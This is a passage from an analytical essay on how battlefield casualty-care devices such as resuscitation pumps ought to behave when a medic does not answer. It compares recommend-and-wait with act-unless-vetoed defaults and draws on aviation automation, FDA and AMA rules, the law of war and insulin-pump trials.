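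Auto GCAS has a good record and Patriot had two disasters because Auto GCAS checks a known position against a known map, while Patriot had to infer what an object was from how it moved, without a reliable signal from the aircraft. The length of the veto window does not explain the difference, since Auto GCAS gives the pilot less time than the Patriot crew had before shooting down the Tornado. Casualty care devices are closer to Patriot, because a low cuff reading can have several causes and the device has to infer which one applies.

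The harm of a wrong action is also not enough on its own to decide which default is better. Suppose a real missile would kill ten people and a wrong launch would kill two. By the formula for comparing the defaults, firing without approval is better if more than 2/(10 + 2), or about 17%, of the unanswered alarms are real. Patriot's automatic mode could then have been justified even if most of those alarms were false, provided that firing at once and never firing were the only choices.

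The crew that hit the Tornado could have waited a few more seconds, which would probably have corrected the classification. Firing early made them safer only if the target was a real threat. Auto GCAS, by contrast, delays its action for as long as it safely can, which gives the pilot as much time as possible to show that the action is unnecessary.

A pump can get some of the same benefit by taking a second reading before it increases the flow. A casualty bleeding at 50 millilitres a minute loses 25 millilitres during a 30-second repeat measurement. At 240 millilitres a minute, the rate in the Army's bench test, the loss is 120 millilitres, so the pump should probably raise the flow moderately at once and go to the maximum only if the second reading agrees with the first. The second reading should not come from the same cuff on the same arm.

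## What users prefer and what rules require

A default with a good safety case can still fail if medics refuse to use the device, or if a regulator or the law of war rules it out.

### Pilots want to be asked

Olson and Sarter's survey of 206 airline pilots is the source of the definitions of management by consent and management by exception. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, when the workload was high and when the task was not critical.

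A medic with three bleeding casualties has little time, a heavy workload and a highly critical task. By the pilots' criteria, the first two favour a pump that acts by itself, and the third favours one that waits for approval.

The pilots' view of critical tasks conflicts with the comparison of harms, because the threshold h/(H + h) depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If both harms in the fluid example were ten times as large, the task would be far more critical but the threshold would still be 0.33. The pilots do have a point about attention, though. Busy people should give what little attention they have to critical decisions, so a device should ask about those most insistently, but this doesn't determine what it should do if no one answers.

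The survey also found that 78.2% of the pilots, about 161 people, had been surprised by automation at some point. This figure covers cockpit automation in general, so it is not evidence against either default. Many pilots said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult or both. A pilot may switch off one function by accident and struggle to stop another. The cancel button on a pump has to avoid both faults, so it must work for a medic in wet gloves but not when a stretcher strap presses against it.

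### What military medics have told researchers

Nemeth, Amos-Binks and colleagues (2022) describe in *Real Time Battlefield Casualty Care Decision Support* how they designed a phone app with help from military medical staff. The app receives a casualty's vital signs from a wearable monitor and estimates the risk of internal bleeding, of shock, and of needing a massive transfusion. The team interviewed 17 medical personnel from the Army, Navy and Air Force, who averaged 17 years' service and four deployments. Each session lasted 45 to 90 minutes and covered the interviewees' usual tasks and rough versions of the app's screens.

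The medics interviewed said that 30 minutes' warning of shock would be more than enough for them to start preventive care. Early warnings make recommend-and-wait more workable because they give the medic several chances to respond. If a medic looks at the casualty every ten minutes and has a 30% chance of dealing with the prompt each time, the chance that they deal with it within 30 minutes is about 66%.

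The app's model predicts shock up to 90 minutes ahead. Given one patient who will go into shock and one who will not, it scores the first higher 83% of the time at the onset of shock and 78% of the time 90 minutes earlier. Those figures come from a hospital's intensive care patients, and the model may do worse with wounded soldiers.

In November 2021, 47 medics tried the monitor on themselves and used the app to assess two simulated casualties. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

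| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The bleeding risk display fits with casualty care practice | 6.2 |
| I am confident about my decisions when using the bleeding risk display | 5.6 |
| I would be more confident in future decisions with this tool than with current ones | 5.1 |
| The tool supports the way I work better than current tools do | 5.0 |

The medics liked the app but were less convinced that it improved on what they already had. All of them assessed the casualties correctly, so the exercise was too easy to show whether more confident medics were also more accurate. The app cannot treat anybody, and none of the statements was about a device that acts by itself.

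Nobody appears to have published a survey since 2024 of medics on whether they would let a device treat a casualty without approval. The closest work is a British trial from October 2025, which used the methods of DARPA's In the Moment programme. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, the researchers first measured how participants made triage decisions, then showed them the choices of a "lead medic" and asked whether they would delegate to it. The lead medic was software that either matched or departed from a participant's own preferences. Pathfinder International reports early findings that a closer match could make people more confident about delegating.

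The researchers did not tell participants at first that the lead medic was software. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared preferences, but it doesn't show whether medics would refuse a decision from a machine that they would accept from a colleague, which is what a device designer most needs to know. And the trial covered triage, which is different from letting a pump change a drug dose.

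Hospital clinicians have been more openly divided, and some object even to a device that recommends and waits. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for time-critical emergencies such as trauma resuscitation, and twelve participants ignored the AI's recommendations. Some thought the recommendations lacked nuance, and others objected that they did not know how the developers had trained the system. A surgical resident had the opposite concern, expecting to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Participants had fewer concerns about software that only gathered and summarised information.

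The Army's planned trial at Fort Rucker should add opinions from medics who have used a self-acting pump. *Study Recruitment Flyer* (2026), from the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL), a partner in the trial, appears to advertise the same trial. It invites medics of all experience levels and does not require familiarity with medical devices. Mixed experience will make the sample more realistic, but medics who volunteer to try autonomous devices may like them more than their colleagues do.

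### What a preference shows about safety

Preferences are good evidence about whether people will use a device, and a device can only help if it is used. In the invented fluid example, with a medic who answers 30% of prompts, the expected harm was 6.60 if the pump waited and 0.65 if it acted unless vetoed. If the medic switched the pump off and nobody adjusted the flow, the harm would be 9. Assuming medics always used the pump that waits, waiting would be the better default only if they switched off the other pump more than 71% of the time.

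The same calculation gives about 11% for a medic who answers 90% of prompts. That figure is too low in practice, because a nearby medic can set the flow by hand when the pump is off. Even so, dislike of a self-acting device is a much stronger argument against it when medics have time to answer prompts than when they don't.

Preferences are poor evidence about which default leads to fewer errors. Pilots preferred to be asked, yet those in Olson and Sarter's simulator often approved proposals they should have rejected. Pressing the button can make people feel in control even when they miss what is wrong with the proposal. Medics might also prefer a default because it protects them from blame, which is a fair concern but separate from the casualty's survival. Nobody seems to have asked wounded soldiers what they would want a pump to do if the medic could not come.

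### The American Medical Association's classes

The American Medical Association maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American doctors use to report their services. *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three classes so that the codes describe it consistently. Assistive software presents relevant data for a physician to interpret. Augmentative software turns data into a new measure, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches conclusions without a physician's involvement.

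The autonomous class has three levels, which differ in what a physician or other qualified professional must do next. The AMA revised them in May 2026, and the table compares the new wording with the earlier version in AMA's *Appendix S* (2025).

| Level | Earlier wording | Wording since May 2026 | Nearest default |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The software offers options, which a physician can contest and must act on to implement | A physician must use judgement to implement or reject the recommendation | Recommend-and-wait |
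| II | The software initiates an option, with an alert or a chance to override; a physician may have to act to implement it | The software must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens | Act-unless-vetoed |
| III | The software initiates treatment, and a physician must take the initiative to contest it | Treatment starts automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes | Closed loop without a countdown |

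The old Level II was confusing because it covered software that initiated an option but might still need a physician to implement it. The new version clearly describes a veto window, but the AMA does not define a reasonable opportunity to veto. Twenty seconds may be reasonable for a doctor at the bedside but not for the medic in the cellar. The same pump could therefore be Level II for one casualty and in effect Level III for the next, depending on where the medic is.

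A device that only recommends can also count as autonomous, because the classification depends on who interprets the data. Someone buying an "autonomous" device for a medical unit therefore still needs to ask what it does if nobody responds.

At Level III, the AMA expects a physician to review the software's performance, typically over several actions, to see whether treatment is reaching its goals. This suits a resuscitation controller, where a clinician sets a target pressure and cannot sensibly judge every change of flow. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that 43 codes have been accepted under the three classes, in fields that include cardiology and insulin dosing. The classes do not certify that a device is safe, and combat medics do not bill for care, so on a battlefield the classes are useful mainly as terms for describing devices.

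### The FDA and decisions under time pressure

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks more directly whether a clinician has time to check the software. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA therefore regulates only some decision support software as devices.

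To escape regulation as a device, software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports a healthcare professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

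The FDA issued revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Under the revision, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestion, and it expects the bias to increase in urgent situations. The agency therefore does not regard a medic's hurried approval as an independent judgement.

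The FDA cites only one source for the effect of urgency, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, which is thin support for a rule that covers so much software. But the pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator also missed more conflicts under time pressure, so the agency is probably right about approvals given in a hurry.

The 2022 guidance discussed time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The revised version moves that discussion to the fourth but leaves the overall approach unchanged, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm also notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

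FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March 2026, gives examples of software that counts as a device. One is software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre, even though it works from a radiologist's report and does not read the scan itself. A triage recommender that proposes whom to evacuate first would very likely be a device too. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours also fails the fourth criterion, but an official added that this does not apply to every prediction of harm within 24 hours. Use in acute care does not automatically make software a device either. The FDA considers how much time the professional has.

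On that reasoning, there might be an argument for Nemeth and colleagues' app, since 30 minutes could be long enough to review a warning. The app would still fail the first criterion because it reads a stream of vital signs from a sensor. Having a medic type in a few separate readings might avoid that problem, because the FDA generally does not treat isolated measurements as a pattern, but it would give the medic more work.

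The FDA regulates software that fails a criterion as a medical device rather than banning it. A pump that changes a casualty's flow is a device under either default, so the guidance gives a designer little reason to choose recommend-and-wait for casualty care. Because the exemption is not available, any regulatory advantage would have to come from an easier review, as Avital and colleagues suggest.

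The guidance is more useful as advice on prompts. The FDA recommends putting the most important information first and telling the user about missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The pump in the cellar could show the proposed 150 millilitres a minute beside the last two pressure readings, with a note that the cuff failed to get a third. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which applies to pumps that adjust fluid or drugs automatically in response to blood pressure, lists algorithm flaws, poor transparency and automation bias among the hazards that automation can introduce.

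### Who may go first

Software that decides the order of treatment must also comply with the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, so an enemy soldier with a worse wound is treated first.

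Article 12 restricts the reasons for giving someone priority and does not mention who or what applies them. A rising pulse is a medical reason to move a casualty up the list, whether a medic or a program makes the change. The article therefore does not seem to require human approval for each reordering, and approval cannot make an unlawful reason lawful.

Researchers in the British trial measured whether participants favoured certain people because of their affiliation or role, and configured some of the software to mirror each participant's tendencies. Pathfinder International adds that the trial covered whether to treat victims before attackers. Studying such preferences in a simulation is harmless, and researchers need to know about them. In the field, software that moved a medic's own unit up the list would breach Article 12, and a medic who shared the preference would be the least likely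 to object. A device should not have such a setting, whichever default it uses.

Even without such a setting, software can disadvantage some people. If a unit's own soldiers wear sensors and the wounded prisoners do not, the software can detect hidden bleeding only in the soldiers, so only they move up the list, even if both groups have it. Each reordering has a medical reason, but the result favours one side. The software could reduce this bias by marking everyone without a sensor as unassessed and prompting the medic to examine them early. Sensor errors can have a similar effect. Fingertip oxygen monitors tend to read too high in people with dark skin, so software that relied on them could rank those casualties as less urgent than they are.

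The expectant category is the hardest to reconcile with the wording of Article 12. A dying person's needs are as urgent as anyone's, so the medical reason for putting him last has to be that the time would save somebody else. Doctors widely accept this when a person has examined the casualty. Article 12 also prohibits wilfully leaving the wounded without medical care. A single software error is not wilful, but a commander who knew that the software often classed treatable people as expectant, and let it keep doing so without requiring approval, would have a weaker defence.

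An automatic list has one legal advantage, because it can record the reading that prompted each change. An investigator looking for changes made for non-medical reasons could check those records more easily than a tired medic's memory.

### Who answers for the action

Many people support recommend-and-wait because it keeps a person answerable. A medic who must approve a dose can explain the decision to the casualty, the family or an inquiry, and expecting to explain it gives the medic a reason to check it. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on trust in medical AI, argues that patients put themselves in clinicians' hands, and that clinicians in return carry a personal, ethical and professional responsibility for them. Software cannot carry that responsibility, so a device that treats a casualty by itself seems to leave a gap in responsibility.

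The reply is that an approval given without time to check shifts blame to the medic without making the casualty any safer. The device chose the dose and framed the question, and the medic had a few seconds between two wounds to press a button. If the dose was wrong, the manufacturer can point to the medic's recorded approval.

Aviation partly supports this reply. Olson reports that human error accounts for 65% to 85% of aircraft accidents, and in many cases the error lay in how the crew interacted with automation. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot was then set to climb while the pilots were trying to land. They did not understand why the aircraft was resisting their inputs, and the autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft stalled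 and crashed, killing 264 people. The accident began with a pilot's mistake, but blaming only the pilot would leave the autopilot's design unchanged.

In another of Olson's examples, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992 meant to enter a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. In the active autopilot mode, the entry set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. A medic could make the same kind of mistake by approving "150" on a pump set to millilitres an hour, thinking it was set to millilitres a minute. The casualty would get 2.5 millilitres a minute instead of 150. The log would contain a valid approval and no sign of the medic's misunderstanding.

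The reply can go too far, because even an imperfect check catches some errors. In Manzey's experiment, nine of the 14 students whose aid waited for approval rejected its wrong diagnosis, though in much easier conditions than a medic's. Whether an approval makes the medic answerable should depend on whether they could realistically have refused. A medic who gets 16 prompts an hour from four casualties probably could, but one who gets 118 could not, and holding that medic answerable would mean blaming them for little more than being present.

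Act-unless-vetoed does not solve this problem, because a medic who fails to cancel a countdown may never have heard it. Blaming that medic would be even less fair than blaming one who pressed a button.

It makes more sense to attach responsibility to decisions people make when they have time. The medic who connects the pump and sets its target pressure and maximum flow can answer for those choices, and the manufacturer can answer for what the pump does within those settings. Commanders can answer for the medic's training and for how many casualties each medic has to supervise. The weakness is that each of them can blame the others, and the manufacturer is a long way from the cellar. Armies should therefore settle in writing, before they issue the device, who is accountable for which decision.

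Besides the approval, the device's log should record what the screen showed, how long the prompt had been visible and which other alarms were sounding. An inquiry could then tell whether the user had considered the decision or approved it in haste, for example two seconds after a third alarm.

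## What a device should do when nobody answers

The no-response action, which is what a device does after the time-out, can take at least six forms, and designers can combine them.

| No-response action | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a new treatment | A pump keeps an opioid dose in the syringe | The casualty needed it |
| Hold the last setting | The pump in the cellar stays at 50 millilitres a minute | The setting becomes wrong as the casualty changes |
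| Return to a baseline | An insulin pump without sensor readings goes back to the rate its user programmed | The baseline does not suit an emergency |
| Act once | Emergency autoland lands the aircraft | One action is not enough |
| Act up to a fixed limit | A defibrillator vest gives at most five shocks | The limit comes too early or too late |
| Call someone else | A siren brings a bystander | Nobody is near |

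Withholding and holding are easy to confuse, but a pump that holds its last setting is still giving a treatment.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Whether a pump should stop when nobody answers depends on what happens to the patient without the treatment. Stopping is usually safest for a lathe or a lift, but it may not be for a pump.

Insulin lowers blood glucose. A person with type 1 diabetes makes almost none, so an insulin pump gives a steady background flow, called the basal rate, plus extra doses at meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death. Stopping the pump when glucose is low protects the patient for a while, but after several hours without insulin, glucose rises and acids called ketones build up in the blood. Severe build-up, called ketoacidosis, can be fatal.

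Stopping the pump can be dangerous for a bleeding casualty from the start. *Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation* explains that blood loss reduces the oxygen reaching the tissues, and the shortfall accumulates as an "oxygen debt" until blood volume is restored. Too much fluid is also harmful. *Hardware-in-Loop Comparison of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers for the Autonomous Management of Hypotension* gives the usual compromise as a systolic pressure of 80 to 90 mmHg until the bleeding is under control.

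No setting on a resuscitation pump is safe indefinitely, so the designer has to choose an action that is safe for a limited time and decide what the pump does next.

### An insulin pump that stops by itself

The MiniMed 530G, an insulin pump that went on sale in the United States in 2013, is the best-documented example of such a sequence. A sensor under the skin sends it a glucose reading every five minutes. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015) describes its threshold suspend feature, for which the user sets a glucose level between 60 and 90 milligrams per decilitre. Doctors generally count anything below 70 as low.

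When a reading reaches the threshold, the pump sounds an alarm and stops the insulin. The user can accept the suspension or restart the flow. If nobody responds, the pump follows a fixed sequence:

1. The siren continues until somebody clears it. After two minutes, the screen shows an emergency message, according to Medtronic's *How to*.
2. The insulin stays off for two hours.
3. The pump resumes the basal rate, whatever the sensor reads.
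4. For the next four hours, the pump cannot suspend automatically, even if the reading is below the threshold.

The pump stops the insulin as the alarm sounds, so the user can't veto this beforehand but can reverse it. This is Inagaki's level 6.5. A countdown would add little, since the user can restart the insulin at any time and missing a few minutes of insulin does almost no harm.

The four-hour gap is the most useful part of the design for other devices. A sensor that wrongly read low could otherwise keep the insulin off all night, but the gap limits an unanswered pump to withholding insulin for at most two hours in every six. If the user accepts the suspension, which shows that they are awake, the pump can stop again after as little as five minutes of insulin, and repeat this for as long as the user keeps accepting. Medtronic kept this distinction in later pumps. After a suspension,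 the feature is usually unavailable for 30 minutes if the user responded, but for up to four hours otherwise, according to Medtronic's *SmartGuard low management suspend quick reference*.

Other manufacturers chose different limits. Tandem's Basal-IQ can stop insulin for at most two hours in any two and a half hours, according to the case report *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes*. Yoo, Kim and Kim report in *Effectiveness of Predicted Low-Glucose Suspend Pump Technology in the Prevention of Hypoglycemia* that the South Korean DIA:CONN G8 has no maximum suspension time.

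| Pump | Longest suspension | Insulin before the next one | Largest possible share of time without insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold suspend, nobody answers | 2 hours | 4 hours | 33% |
| Threshold suspend, user accepts every time | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 96% |
| Basal-IQ | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 80% |
| DIA:CONN G8 | No limit | No minimum | 100% |

Basal-IQ and the DIA:CONN G8 can have looser limits because they restart the insulin once glucose begins to recover. Threshold suspend does not, so it relies on its limit to restart the insulin. A resuscitation controller that slows down as the pressure rises can also have a looser limit while its sensor works, but it needs a strict one when the sensor cannot be trusted.

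### The ASPIRE In-Home trial

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested the feature in 247 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 16 to 70, who used their pumps at home for three months. To enter, patients needed at least two night-time lows during a two-week run-in. A low meant sensor readings of 65 or less for more than 20 minutes without the patient interacting with the pump.

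The researchers randomly assigned patients to a pump with threshold suspend or a similar pump without it. The control pump also had a sensor and could sound a low-glucose alert, but the user had to stop the insulin by hand. The trial is unusually relevant to the choice of default because it compared a device that only warns with one that also acts when nobody responds.

| | Threshold suspend | Control |
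|---|---|---|
| Patients | 121 | 126 |
| Night-time lows per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of a night-time low (depth multiplied by duration) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Night-time readings below 70 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Change in glycated haemoglobin, in percentage points | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Severe episodes (coma, seizure or a need for medical help) | 0 | 4 |

With threshold suspend, lows were 32% less frequent and, on average, 37.5% smaller. Glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the past few months, barely changed in either group. The groups differed by 0.05 percentage points, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept any difference under 0.4.

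All four severe episodes occurred in the control group, which would happen about 7% of the time even if the feature made no difference. In one of them, the sensor never read below 76. Nearly all the suspensions in the trial happened with the threshold at 70, and a pump at that setting would not have stopped this patient's insulin, because its rule for when nobody answers would never have been triggered.

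The best evidence on the no-response action itself comes from 1,438 nights when the insulin stayed off for the full two hours.

| Sensor glucose | When insulin resumed | Two hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.6 | 168.8 |
| Below 70 | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| 70 to 200 | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| Above 200 | 2.2% | 26.0% |

In a third of cases, the pump resumed insulin while the patient's glucose was still low, and if nobody had answered the alarm, it could not suspend again for four hours. Few patients were still low two hours later. Eating could account for part of the recovery, but Bergenstal and colleagues don't know how many patients had eaten in the meantime. High glucose was also a risk, as a quarter of readings were above 200 by then.

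Stopping insulin raises glucose slowly because insulin already under the skin keeps acting. Average glucose was 65.6 when the suspensions began and 69.8 an hour later.

Medtronic funded the trial and employed some of the researchers. The same kind of sensor triggered the suspensions and measured the lows, so an inaccurate sensor would have distorted both. ACP Diabetes Monthly's *Insulin pumps with a sensor and threshold-suspend reduced nocturnal hypoglycemia* (2013) includes a commentary criticising the trial for excluding people with a history of severe hypoglycaemia, who might gain most. The trial excluded those with more than one severe episode in the previous six months.

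The FDA accepted that the feature probably does more good than harm, but did not accept that the trial had shown glucose control to be unaffected. Patients had to use the feature only at night, and three months is a short time for a change in glycated haemoglobin to show. Ketones were slightly more common with threshold suspend. Daily urine tests were negative 94.8% of the time, against 96.2% in the control group. Nobody developed ketoacidosis, but withholding insulin would be expected to raise ketones.

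The trial is good evidence that a device that acts when nobody answers can do better than one that only sounds an alarm. But this evidence applies to a mild action that a person can reverse, with a strict time limit, and doubling the flow of blood to a casualty is a much stronger action.

### When silence is the trigger

Some insulin pumps stop delivery when nobody has pressed a button for a set time. Medtronic's *Auto Suspend* explains that users then see an alarm and have to select "Resume Basal" to restart the insulin. Tandem's t:slim X2 has a similar feature, which gives the user 30 seconds to respond before the pump shuts down, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Auto-Off Alarm on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump*.

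The feature is meant to protect someone whom low glucose has already made unconscious. Diabetesnet's *Reminders and Alerts for Safety* calls it a potential lifesaver for people who travel or live alone. But the pump doesn't check glucose, so it also stops insulin for someone who has slept late with normal or high glucose, and the insulin stays off until they notice. Threshold suspend is safer on both counts because it stops insulin only after a low reading and restarts it automatically.

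Manufacturers seem to have become wary of this feature. Tandem Diabetes Care's *User Settable Alerts and Alarms*, from an earlier manual, gives a preset time of 12 hours. On the t:slim X2, the feature is off unless the user turns it on. Tandem now warns that the alarm can come unexpectedly and leave users unprepared for the insulin to stop.

The DIA:CONN G8 does the reverse when it loses contact. Its software runs on a remote server and reaches the pump through a phone app. If the pump and the app lose their connection for 30 minutes or more, the pump resumes insulin. The user's glucose may still be low, which the pump cannot detect without the link, but stopping insulin indefinitely would eventually harm every user. Yoo and colleagues studied 40 users and found that the feature was disconnected during lows for a median of eight minutes a day.

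Threshold suspend responds to a low reading that nobody answers, auto suspend responds to the lack of an answer alone, and the disconnected pump responds to the loss of its instructions. An auto suspend feature on a resuscitation pump would be a serious mistake, because it would stop the infusion for the casualties whom a medic had left alone for longest.

### How long the veto window should be

A device that acts unless vetoed needs a veto window long enough for a medic to catch an error but short enough that the right treatment still comes in time. The formula below balances these two needs. It is an original calculation, not a published model, and applies only when the comparison of harms has already favoured acting over waiting.

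Suppose medics answer at a steady rate of λ per second, with an average response time of 1/λ seconds. The chance that a medic answers within a window of w seconds is then 1 − e^(−λw). As before, p is the chance that the proposal is right, h is the harm of a wrong treatment and d is the chance that a medic who answers catches a wrong proposal. Each second of delay adds harm c if the treatment is needed. To keep the formula simple, assume that medics never block a right proposal and that the device always waits out the whole window.

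expected harm = (1 − p)h[1 − d(1 − e^(−λw))] + pcw

One more second of window brings an answer with probability λe^(−λw). That answer prevents harm h if the proposal is wrong and the medic notices. The same second costs c if the proposal is right. The best window, w*, is where these balance:

(1 − p)hdλe^(−λw) = pc

w* = (1/λ) ln[(1 − p)hdλ/(pc)]

If the logarithm is negative, even the first second costs more than it is worth and the best window is zero. With the invented fluid numbers (p of 0.9, h of 5, d of 0.8) and c at 0.001 units of harm a second, the results are:

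| Average response time | Best window | Chance of an answer within it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 38 seconds | 98% |
| 30 seconds | 81 seconds | 93% |
| 2 minutes | 157 seconds | 73% |
| 5 minutes | 118 seconds | 33% |
| 10 minutes | Zero | None |

As the medic's average response time increases, the best countdown gets longer at first, then shorter, and reaches zero when the average is about 7.4 minutes. A long countdown is most useful when the medic is a few minutes away, but if the medic is ten minutes away, it only delays treatment.

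The window also depends heavily on c. If faster bleeding made each second ten times as harmful, the best window for a medic who averages 30 seconds would fall from 81 seconds to 12. Few students in Manzey's experiment could have checked a proposal in that time.

If the medic can press a button to agree early, either answer ends the wait, so the average delay is shorter. In this model, the response rate is steady, so a medic who has not yet answered is as likely to do so in the next second as in the last one. If it is worth waiting one second, it is therefore worth waiting the next, and the best window would be either zero or endless.

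A medic who has not answered for two minutes is probably no longer there. The ASPIRE records support this. Among night-time suspensions, 49% ended within ten minutes, but only 15% of the remainder ended in the next ten. These figures don't measure response time alone, since some users chose to let the suspension run.

Suppose the device starts by assuming that the medic is equally likely to be nearby, with an average response time of 30 seconds, or to have left for good. Each second of silence lowers the chance that the medic is nearby. With the fluid numbers, waiting stops being worthwhile once that chance falls below about 7%, which happens after 79 seconds. The simpler formula gives almost the same time, 81 seconds, though the closeness is partly luck. The device could also use better information than even odds. For example, if a radio tag showed that the medic had walked away, the countdown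 could be much shorter.

### An unattended casualty

Suppose the medic in the cellar has to leave the pump for an hour to help carry another casualty to a vehicle. Two full units of blood, about a litre, hang beside the first casualty. A few minutes after the medic leaves, the pressure reads 52 and the software again computes an increase from 50 to 150 millilitres a minute.

When nobody is likely to answer, the window formula gives zero, so the pump should raise the flow at once. It should still sound its tone and send a radio message, since a passing soldier or a distant doctor may be able to help. If a doctor on the radio answers within a minute on average, the formula gives a window of two minutes, and a countdown becomes worthwhile.

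At 150 millilitres a minute, the pump would use up the litre of blood in less than seven minutes. That may save the casualty. But if the cuff has slipped or air is trapped in his chest, the pump would have wasted the blood, so the action needs a limit.

The casualty's response to each portion of blood helps show where that limit should be. Suppose, using invented figures, that 250 millilitres fails to raise blood pressure in 30% of the casualties who need more blood and in 90% of those who don't. Each failure then divides the odds that the casualty needs more blood by three.

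| Blood given without a rise in pressure | Chance that more is right | What the pump should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Give 250 ml |
| 250 ml | 75% | Give 250 ml |
| 500 ml | 50% | Give 250 ml |
| 750 ml | 25% | Stop the rapid flow |

The comparison of harms favoured giving another portion as long as the chance of a response was above 33%, so the pump should stop the rapid flow after three portions without a response, about five minutes in. If the harm of a wrong portion doubled as fluid built up, the threshold would rise to 50% and the third portion would no longer be clearly worth giving. A cap of 500 to 750 millilitres without a response therefore seems reasonable, though better data on how casualties respond could easily change it.

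The pump could slow the flow instead of stopping it, giving the last 250 millilitres over the 55 minutes until the medic is due, at about 4.5 millilitres a minute. It should also repeat its call for help, because a casualty who has not responded to 750 millilitres probably needs treatment that a pump cannot give.

If the pressure does rise, the controller slows down, but a slow hidden bleed could still draw in litre after litre, so the pump also needs a cap on the total. Rodgers and colleagues let their controllers continue with lactated Ringer's, a salt solution, once the capped supply of blood had run out. That is sensible in a laboratory, but for an unattended casualty the salt solution needs its own limit, because several litres of it dilute the blood. No experiment shows where that limit should be, but one litre would be a cautious start.

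Software limits can also fail. During ASPIRE, 15 suspensions ran longer than the specified two hours, and four of them, all in one patient, lasted between 4.7 and 6.8 hours. None caused harm, and Medtronic fixed the fault. A medic can guard against a similar fault in a fluid pump by connecting no more fluid than the casualty could safely receive.

### Doubtful readings

An insulin pump can wait several minutes when sensor readings stop. Tandem's Control-IQ, which adjusts the basal rate every five minutes, returns to the programmed rate after 20 minutes without readings, according to Advocate Health (2026). A casualty bleeding at 240 millilitres a minute would lose 4.8 litres in that time, nearly all the blood in an adult's body, so a resuscitation pump needs a similar rule that takes effect within about two minutes.

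For the casualty in the cellar, the rule could be:

- If a reading is missing or very different from the one before, the pump holds its flow and measures again at once, with a second sensor if it has one.
- If it has no believable reading after two minutes, it changes to a fallback flow that the medic set before leaving.
- If the last believable readings were falling, it first gives one portion of 250 millilitres, which counts towards the cap.
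- If a single sensor reads high, the pump can slow to the fallback flow but cannot stop.

The medic can calculate the fallback flow by dividing the volume of blood available by the time they expect to be away. A litre over an hour is about 17 millilitres a minute. That is too little for a casualty who is bleeding heavily, but it keeps the line open and makes the blood last until the medic is due back, and the medic chose it after looking at the patient.

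The last item on the list guards against a sensor that reads too high, which would otherwise leave the pump idle while the casualty bled. Threshold suspend has the same protection, because if nobody answers, a low reading can stop the insulin for only two hours. The FDA is particularly concerned about repeated suspensions when the first was a mistake.

### What the next carer needs to know

The person who reaches the casualty may not be the medic who left. The MiniMed 530G stores 90 days of history, and its screen can graph the past 3, 6, 12 or 24 hours. A carer arriving in the cellar has perhaps half a minute to spare for the pump, so the most important facts should fit on one screen:

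- the volume given, and how much of it nobody approved
- the blood pressure before and after
- which sensors were in doubt, and for how long
- the current flow and the reason for it
- any vetoes still in force

In the example, the screen might show that the pump gave 750 millilitres in five minutes without a rise in pressure, that nobody answered, and that the flow is now 4.5 millilitres a minute. A carer who knows this would look for trapped air or a hidden bleed before hanging another bag. A carer who sees only a reading of 52 might well repeat the treatment that has just failed. The commentary in ACP Diabetes Monthly makes a similar point about insulin. Patients who never learn that their pump suspended itself cannot correct whatever made their glucose fall, so their glucose may fall again.

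The pump's record must also stay with the casualty, even if the evacuation crew replaces the pump with its own. Medics already write treatments on a card attached to the casualty, and whoever disconnects the pump should copy the total volume given onto that card.

### When a veto should expire

A medic might cancel an increase because the cuff has slipped, refit the cuff and leave. If the veto lasted indefinitely, it would block the right treatment an hour later. The MiniMed 530G raises a cancelled suspension again if the reading is still low after an interval that the user sets between 5 and 60 minutes.

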